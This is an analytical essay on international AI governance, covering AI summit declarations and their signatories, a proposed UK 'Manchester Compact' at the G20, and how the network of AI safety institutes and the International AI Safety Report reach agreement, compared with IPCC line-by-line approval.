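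The declaration committed its signatories to very little. It mostly described projects that some of them had already launched, such as a platform for public-interest AI and a group of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs. Governments that wanted more could join side agreements, and Britain signed ones on sustainability and cybersecurity. A coalition on AI's environmental effects had 91 partners, only ten of them countries, according to the French ecology ministry's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025).

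### New Delhi

India organised its AI Impact Summit in February 2026 around seven themes, which it called chakras. Only one concerned secure and trustworthy AI. EU officials began considering the planned declaration in mid-January, and by 10 February they had a revised version, the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026). The text India released on 21 February differs from that version only in corrections to the English.

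Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that the declaration came out a day late. Since the wording hardly changed, India probably spent the extra day collecting signatures. The declaration had 88 when it came out, from 86 countries and two international organisations, and 91 three days later, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The list of signatories published by the AI Impact Summit (2026) includes the United States and China, Russia and Ukraine, and Iran and Israel.

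Such a list was possible because signing required almost nothing. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in about three pages. The signatories mostly "take note" of charters and platforms, as the second climate conference did with a declaration it could not adopt. China endorsed the text, although *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* reports that one participant called Chinese attendance "almost nonexistent" because the dates clashed with Chinese New Year.

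The New Delhi text does not contain the words "inclusive", "diversity" or "multilateral". India may have left them out to get the United States to sign, though other governments may also have been happy with a blander text.

Britain signed too, although the declaration has less on global governance than the Paris text and, on security, says only that understanding "potential security aspects" remains important. If governance and security had been Britain's main concerns in Paris, it would probably have refused to sign this declaration as well. It more likely refused in Paris because it did not want to sign a declaration that the United States had rejected.

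### One risk in four declarations

| Summit | Who signed | US | China | Risks from the most advanced models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Possible "catastrophic" harm; understanding it is "especially urgent" |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers) | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Examples of severe risks and a plan for thresholds |
| Paris, February 2025 | 61 countries and blocs | No | Yes | Praise for the earlier summits; nothing on thresholds |
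| New Delhi, February 2026 | 88 countries and organisations, later 91 | Yes | Yes | None; neither "risk" nor "safety" appears |

As the list of signatories grew after Seoul, the summit declarations covered dangerous models less, partly because of who was invited. Before the UN Dialogue of July 2026, organisers asked governments, companies and others for their priorities. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). A host that invites many countries without large AI companies will hear more about access to AI than about frontier risks. But the hosts' own interests and the change of government in Washington also shifted attention away from those risks, and four summits are too few to separate these causes.

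Signing individually also made it easy to drop the subject. Wording adopted by consensus, like the Dubai text on fossil fuels, stands until everyone agrees to replace it. An AI summit host starts with a new draft and can leave out what the last host included without anyone's permission. This freedom helps a host who wants a strong text, but it also lets a successor write a weaker one.

Companies also made separate promises in New Delhi, called the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments (Global Government Forum, *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit*, 2026). These dealt with data on how people use AI and with testing models in more languages, so they did not continue the promises on severe risks that companies had made in Seoul.

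### Military AI

The Paris declaration covers only civil uses of AI. A separate series of summits, REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain), covers military uses, and governments also choose whether to endorse the outcome documents. In The Hague in February 2023, about 60 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed a short call to action. In Seoul in September 2024, 96 countries attended and about 60, including the United States but not China, endorsed a more detailed "blueprint". In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of 85 countries signed, and neither the United States nor China did.

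Fewer states signed as the texts became more concrete, which fits the idea that demanding texts attract fewer signatories. The change of government in Washington is another possible explanation, at least for the American refusal to sign. Unlike the majority in the talks on autonomous weapons, the 35 signatories could go ahead without consensus, but the two countries whose military AI worries them most did not join.

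### Burnham's Manchester Compact

Switzerland is due to host the next AI summit, in Geneva in 2027. Britain plans to take frontier AI risk to the G20, whose presidency it will hold that year. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact" based on the principle that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction.

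*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four "guardrails". People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve purposes such as science and medicine and stay out of the hands of "bad actors". Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish details of possible international standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami in December.

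Like the AI summits, the G20 has no treaty or permanent secretariat, but its members (19 countries, the EU and the African Union) agree their declarations by consensus. At the G20, Burnham cannot choose the guests, and the United States, China, Russia or any other member can block the compact, whereas Britain could have published the Bletchley declaration without any of them.

The benefit of raising human control of AI in the G20 is that members cannot avoid the subject as easily. A government that does not sign an AI summit declaration just stays off the list of signatories. In the G20, it would have to object in front of the other members, which is awkward but possible if it says it objects only to the details.

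### What the G20 has already agreed

In September 2026, under the American presidency, G20 ministers agreed the *Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (G20, 2026) in Chapel Hill, North Carolina. Under the principles, governments should apply existing laws where they can, write new rules only to fill gaps, consider what they lose by delaying a technology, and "preserve national sovereignty" in this area. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said getting everyone to agree had been an "enormous amount of work", according to *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (The Star, 2026). Leaders are due to adopt the principles in December.

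Stan (2026) reports in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* that the United States went into the meeting asking members not to create new bodies to oversee AI. The Star says the principles contain this request, but the published text does not mention new bodies or name AI. The United States got the general direction it wanted, but not its most specific demand.

That leaves Britain some room. The principles allow new rules for "novel considerations that existing legal frameworks cannot adequately address", and AI that improves itself without human direction is a good candidate. They also support international standards that set a goal and let companies decide how to reach it. A compact that called for proof of human control, without specifying who must regulate it, could fit this wording, though a new inspection agency probably could not.

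The previous year's declaration suggests that the presidency matters. In November 2025, with South Africa presiding, the G20 adopted a declaration "by consensus" despite American opposition, as ThePrint's *Solidarity, equality and sustainability key pillars of inclusive growth, says G20 Declaration* reports. The United States had boycotted the summit, so it wasn't there to object. According to the Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance*, that declaration aligned with UNESCO's framework for ethical AI. Ten months later, with the United States presiding, the emphasis was on growth and light regulation. The contrast is not clear evidence of a chair's influence, because the United States also went from being absent to having a veto.

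The G20 can sometimes record a disagreement without abandoning the whole text. In September 2026, China agreed to only part of a statement by finance ministers because it objected to wording on trade imbalances and debt, according to MLex's *G20 members agree to innovation statement, split with China on global trade* (2026). Burnham could accept a similar reservation, but the compact would lose most of its value if the United States or China reserved its position on human control.

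### Can Britain broker it?

Burnham has presented Britain as an "honest broker" (Stanciuc, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, 2026). But he is openly keen on safety rules, so he is closer to state E than to a neutral chair. By Kydd's logic, this could make him more believable when he tells other keen governments that Washington or Beijing will go no further. He has also named the agreement before anyone has negotiated it, and his government wants it before introducing its own AI law (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026). Other governments will know that he needs a result, and may expect him to accept a weak one.

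Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico analysis, compares the plan with Gordon Brown's use of the G20 to strengthen financial regulation after the 2008 crisis. Brown had an advantage that Burnham lacks. Banks had already failed in several countries, so the status quo was bad for nearly everyone and leaders could accept a wide range of measures. Governments now disagree about how close a loss of control over AI is, and those with leading AI companies benefit from the status quo.

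The G20's record on AI is only partly encouraging. Turobov (2025) examined 71 G20 documents from 2016 to 2024 and found no language about a race or rivalry between countries in the group's work on AI governance. The members seem to have kept great-power competition out of the discussion. Burnham's proposal would bring it in, because checks on the most advanced models would apply mainly to American and Chinese developers.

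### Many signatures or firm commitments

The strongest argument for a weak declaration that many countries sign is that it can get rival governments to agree on a description of a problem. At Bletchley, the United States and China both accepted that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. Officials can cite that statement when dealing with either country, and governments used it six months later to justify more detailed work in Seoul. Including many countries also gives a say to those that have no leading AI companies but will be affected by the technology. The New Delhi declaration is a poor example of these benefits because it describes no danger that anyone could later act on.

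A text with few signatories can include more demanding commitments. The ten governments that signed the Seoul annex with the EU could plan joint scientific work without finding wording that 80 others would accept. But a few changes of policy can undo such a text. The ministers in Seoul had planned to have thresholds ready for the summit in France, but by February 2025 the largest signatory had a new government, and the Paris declaration did not mention thresholds.

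Whether an agreement needs both the United States and China depends on what it commits its signatories to do. Tanner and colleagues report, citing the UN's scientific panel, that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. An agreement to limit dangerous models would need both countries, much as the ozone agreement needed China and India, but an agreement to compare testing methods can be useful with only one of them or neither. The two powers are also building their own groups. In June 2026 the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement in favour of AI growth, and in July 29 countries signed an agreement to set up China's World AI Cooperation Organization.

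A host can avoid choosing between wide support and stronger commitments by attaching an annex for the states that want to do more. The Americans did something like this in Chapel Hill. All G20 members agreed on objectives for AI and jobs, and companies and research institutions voluntarily sign *The AI Prosperity Compact* (US Commerce Department, 2026), which includes a pledge on worker training. Burnham could ask the whole G20 to accept the principle of human control and let willing governments sign an annex on incident reports and outside checks. But reluctant members may push everything difficult into the annex, leaving even less in the main text.

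Hosts can also do more to agree on what carries over from one summit to the next. Sharing the chair is not enough, since India co-chaired the Paris summit with France and still replaced most of the content a year later. The work is more likely to last if hosts give it to a permanent group of officials. Governments dropped frontier risks from the New Delhi declaration, but the network of AI safety institutes that grew out of the Seoul annex did not need that declaration to keep working.

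## The network of AI safety institutes and the International AI Safety Report

AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI systems and study their risks. The network that links them mostly works on testing methods, so when two institutes get different results, they can often find out why by comparing their code. It is harder to keep politics out of writing a scientific assessment, because somebody has to choose the wording and governments may care a great deal about it.

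### No published voting rule

In the Seoul Statement of Intent of May 2024, ten countries and the EU declared a "shared ambition to develop an international network". They listed possible activities, such as exchanging tests and monitoring incidents, but did not specify who would lead the network or how it would make decisions. Germany and Italy signed but take part only through the EU, and Kenya joined before the first meeting, so the network then had nine member countries and the EU.

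Shortly before that meeting, CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) described the decision rule as "consensus or opt-in only" by default. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) found no formal procedure for making decisions or judging who could join. The network also had no secretariat, so the British and American institutes organised the meetings and relayed information among members.

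The members met in San Francisco in November 2024 with the United States as the first chair. All ten agreed on a mission statement and planned to discuss governance at the meeting, according to a fact sheet on the launch from NIST (2024), the American standards agency that houses the US institute. The members have not published a voting rule or procedures for admitting members or choosing a chair.

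In December 2025 the network's members met in San Diego and confirmed a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* that Britain had become "Network Coordinator", but did not explain how the members had chosen Britain, how long the job would last or what powers came with it. The new name omits "safety", a word the British and American institutes had both removed from their own names earlier that year (Hersey and Yoo, 2025, *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name*).

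The network had the same ten members when it met in Seoul in July 2026. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the network had just finished its first guidance document and planned more, especially on testing AI agents (systems that plan and use tools to carry out tasks).

### Three institutes test one model

In October and November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama-3.1 405B, a freely available model from Meta. They wanted to learn how to test together, so they used public question sets that were already too easy to reveal much about the model.

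The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reported that, when testing a model on school maths problems, the American team measured 96.4% accuracy and the British team 94.8%, but the Singaporean team only 89.9%. The teams shared their code and output logs, read the transcripts together, and traced the gap to differences in how their software extracted the model's answers and how much text it allowed the model to write while reasoning. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

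They also tested the model on reading comprehension, including some questions with no answer in the text. The Americans scored it at 82.7, Singapore at 77.5 and the British at 73.3. There was no bug this time, but the Americans had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent longer improving their instructions, while the other two had kept theirs basic.

The institutes reported how the scores varied with the method instead of negotiating a single figure. A single figure would have hidden the most useful result, which was that a tester's phrasing of the instructions can change a score by almost ten points.

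### A larger test, with room to disagree

The second exercise, in February 2025, looked at how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The third, published that July, dealt with AI agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists nine participants, every member except the United States, though one of the cybersecurity tests ran on code from the American institute.

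Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. It ran 156 tasks in each of nine languages, including English, on two models. The other institutes helped translate the tasks and judged whether the agents had behaved safely. A large model with private weights passed about 46% of the time on average, and a smaller open one about 23%.

Checking the logs could not settle some disagreements between the human judges. For example, an agent might send someone's personal data to a doctor without removing the name. Whether that counts as a failure depends on what one thinks an agent should do, so the institutes had to discuss it. They recommended that participants in future exercises agree on how to judge such cases before testing starts.

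The exercise also used AI models as judges, and France disagreed with their instructions, which required the judges to work out the type of task even though the testers already knew it. France wrote different instructions and tried them on another model. Korea ran its own tests with different settings and model sizes. Both sets of results appear in the report, separate from the main safety findings. If the participants had needed to reach consensus on a single text, France would have had to persuade the others or give way.

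Britain led the cybersecurity strand and ran the tests with the EU and Australia. The three used two models and the same basic set-up, then varied one setting at a time. For instance, doubling the amount of text a model could process hardly improved its success rate.

This loose way of working makes errors easier to miss. In the detailed cybersecurity analysis, Model E did worse when the testers made its output more random, while Model F was barely affected. The list of key findings swaps the two models. The report names 70 contributors, and an editor responsible for the whole text might have caught the mistake.

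It also identifies the models only by letters. That probably made publication easier, since no company or government had a bad result to dispute, but it prevents outsiders from using the scores to choose between products.

### Guidance in everyone's name

Writing guidance on how to test requires more agreement than running a test. In February 2026 the network published eight points of agreement and five open questions in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Members agreed on fairly general points, for example that testers should decide what to measure before they begin and should report how uncertain their results are. They did not agree on how flexible a template for test reports should be.

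The network's members published the points they agreed on without waiting to settle the rest. Three members later wrote articles on open questions under their own names. Canada's institute, for instance, argued that testers should share as much as possible about their methods but withhold details that could help people misuse a model.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the guidance document that the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science finished in July, covers tests that software can mark automatically. It leaves out attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of agents, tests of how likely a model is to misbehave, and studies of whether people do a task better with AI than without it. These methods matter a great deal for the severe risks that governments discussed at Bletchley and Seoul. The narrow scope looks like a lowest common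 denominator, though the network gives the practical reason that new testing organisations will probably start with automated tests.

Voluntary guidance can still matter if companies and governments start to expect it, so it matters who shaped the text. Britain had said that as coordinator it would lead the drafting in 2026, but the document builds mainly on draft guidance that NIST had already written. NIST said in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that the preliminary consensus reflected many of the US institute's own efforts, and that the institute would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests".

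The Americans no longer held the chair, so their influence seems to have come from having a detailed text ready when the others wanted one. That doesn't mean the guidance is biased, since NIST has long experience of measurement and the other members may have thought its draft was good. But anyone worried about a coordinating country steering the work also has reason to look at which member supplies the first draft.

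### Bengio's report

The signatories of the Seoul statement also said they would use assessments such as the International AI Safety Report to guide their policies. The British government commissioned the report at the Bletchley summit, and its AI Security Institute provides the secretariat. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the report.

Bengio and the writers, who are independent experts, control the report's text. Governments and international organisations nominate an advisory panel, whose members comment on drafts but cannot veto any of the text. The report summarises evidence and makes no policy recommendations. It carries a notice that it does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it.

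This arrangement lets the writers work quickly. The first full edition came out in January 2025. After the writers finished the text, OpenAI announced strong results from a new model, so Bengio added a chair's note about them. Two short updates followed that autumn, and a second edition came out on 3 February 2026. If dozens of governments had needed to approve each update, some findings would have been out of date by publication.

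More than 30 countries and international organisations backed the 2026 edition, including Britain, China and the EU. The United States had supported the first edition but did not back the second. Later the same month it endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which doesn't mention risk. Bengio did not need American approval to publish, so the refusal did not change the report, but it left American officials free to disown the findings.

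### Line by line in the climate panel

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, gives governments much more control. Scientists write long chapters, which governments accept as a whole. But government delegates must agree by consensus on every line of the short summary for policymakers, the part that most officials read. They do this in a session that usually lasts at least a week, with the scientists there to check that each sentence still matches the chapters. If the delegates can't reach consensus, the IPCC's rules allow differing views to go on record.

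| | International AI Safety Report | IPCC summary for policymakers |
|---|---|---|
| Final wording | Chair and writers | Governments, with authors checking accuracy |
| What an unhappy government can do | Comment on drafts, or withhold its backing | Hold up a sentence, or record its view |
| Speed | Roughly yearly, with updates in between | Several years between full assessments |

The best-known example of governments removing material during approval comes from Berlin in April 2014, when they cut figures that grouped countries' emissions by income from the summary on how to limit climate change. Some developing countries feared that others would use the figures against them in the negotiations that led to the Paris Agreement.

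Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, wrote afterwards that governments would accept the section on that subject only if the authors removed anything that made any government uncomfortable. By his account, this meant cutting almost three quarters of the text, and he suggested calling the result a "Summary by Policymakers".

The deleted material stayed in the longer report, and Berlin was an extreme case. In a 2016 study, Katharine Mach and colleagues compared successive drafts of the summaries from the same round of assessment and found that the text generally grew longer during approval, partly because governments asked for explanations. The subjects most at risk of being cut seem to be those that bear directly on who should do what. If the AI report went through the same approval process, a comparison of American and Chinese models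 would probably be harder to keep than an explanation of how models work.

Governments find it harder to dispute the science once they have approved it. At a session in Madrid in 1995, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait opposed the statement that there was "a discernible human influence on global climate". The delegates approved it anyway, and negotiators could then cite it as a finding that governments had accepted.

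But a government that approves a report may not support it later. In October 2018 governments approved the summary of the IPCC's report on 1.5°C of warming. Two months later, at the climate conference in Katowice, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let the conference "welcome" the report. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to leave the IPCC. Letting the United States edit the AI report might therefore have weakened it without securing lasting American support.

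### Which work needs everyone

| Work | Whose consent it needs |
|---|---|
| A statement in the network's name | Every member |
| A shared standard | Every member that will apply it |
| A joint test of a public model | The institutes taking part |
| A test of an unreleased model | The company and any institute that controls access |
| A scientific finding | Its authors, with dissent on record |

Getting consent to a standard is slow but worthwhile, because a standard is useful only if many institutes follow it. Waiting for every member before running a test would mostly cause delay. The 2025 exercise went ahead without the United States and still produced results that others could build on.

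Unreleased models are an exception. Adan and colleagues pointed out that companies had chosen to share them with particular institutes, mainly the British and American ones, and advised against extending that access to the whole network. The information is sensitive, and companies might share less if they expected it to be passed on. This gives those two institutes something close to a veto over what the others can learn about the newest models, and changing the network's decision rule would not remove it.

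A rotating chair would spread influence over the agenda, but *Safer together*, an article from the research group The Future Society, warns that priorities may drift with each new host and that a rotating secretariat may lose institutional memory. A permanent secretariat in one country would avoid these problems but could let that country dominate. A secretariat inside the UN or the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries) would have more legitimacy but might be slow. CSIS suggested giving more say to members that contribute more, which would have favoured the United States and Britain.

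Adan and colleagues proposed a compromise that seems the most practical option, a small secretariat with permanent places for the most developed institutes and a few rotating places for others. Its staff could keep the test code and the history of each draft when the coordinator changes. They could also publish the first draft of any guidance with members' comments, as the IPCC does with its review comments, so that outsiders could see whose proposals were kept.

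It would also make the work less dependent on Britain, which now coordinates the network and provides the secretariat for Bengio's report. If a British government lost interest in AI safety or cut the institute's budget, someone else would have to take over both jobs.
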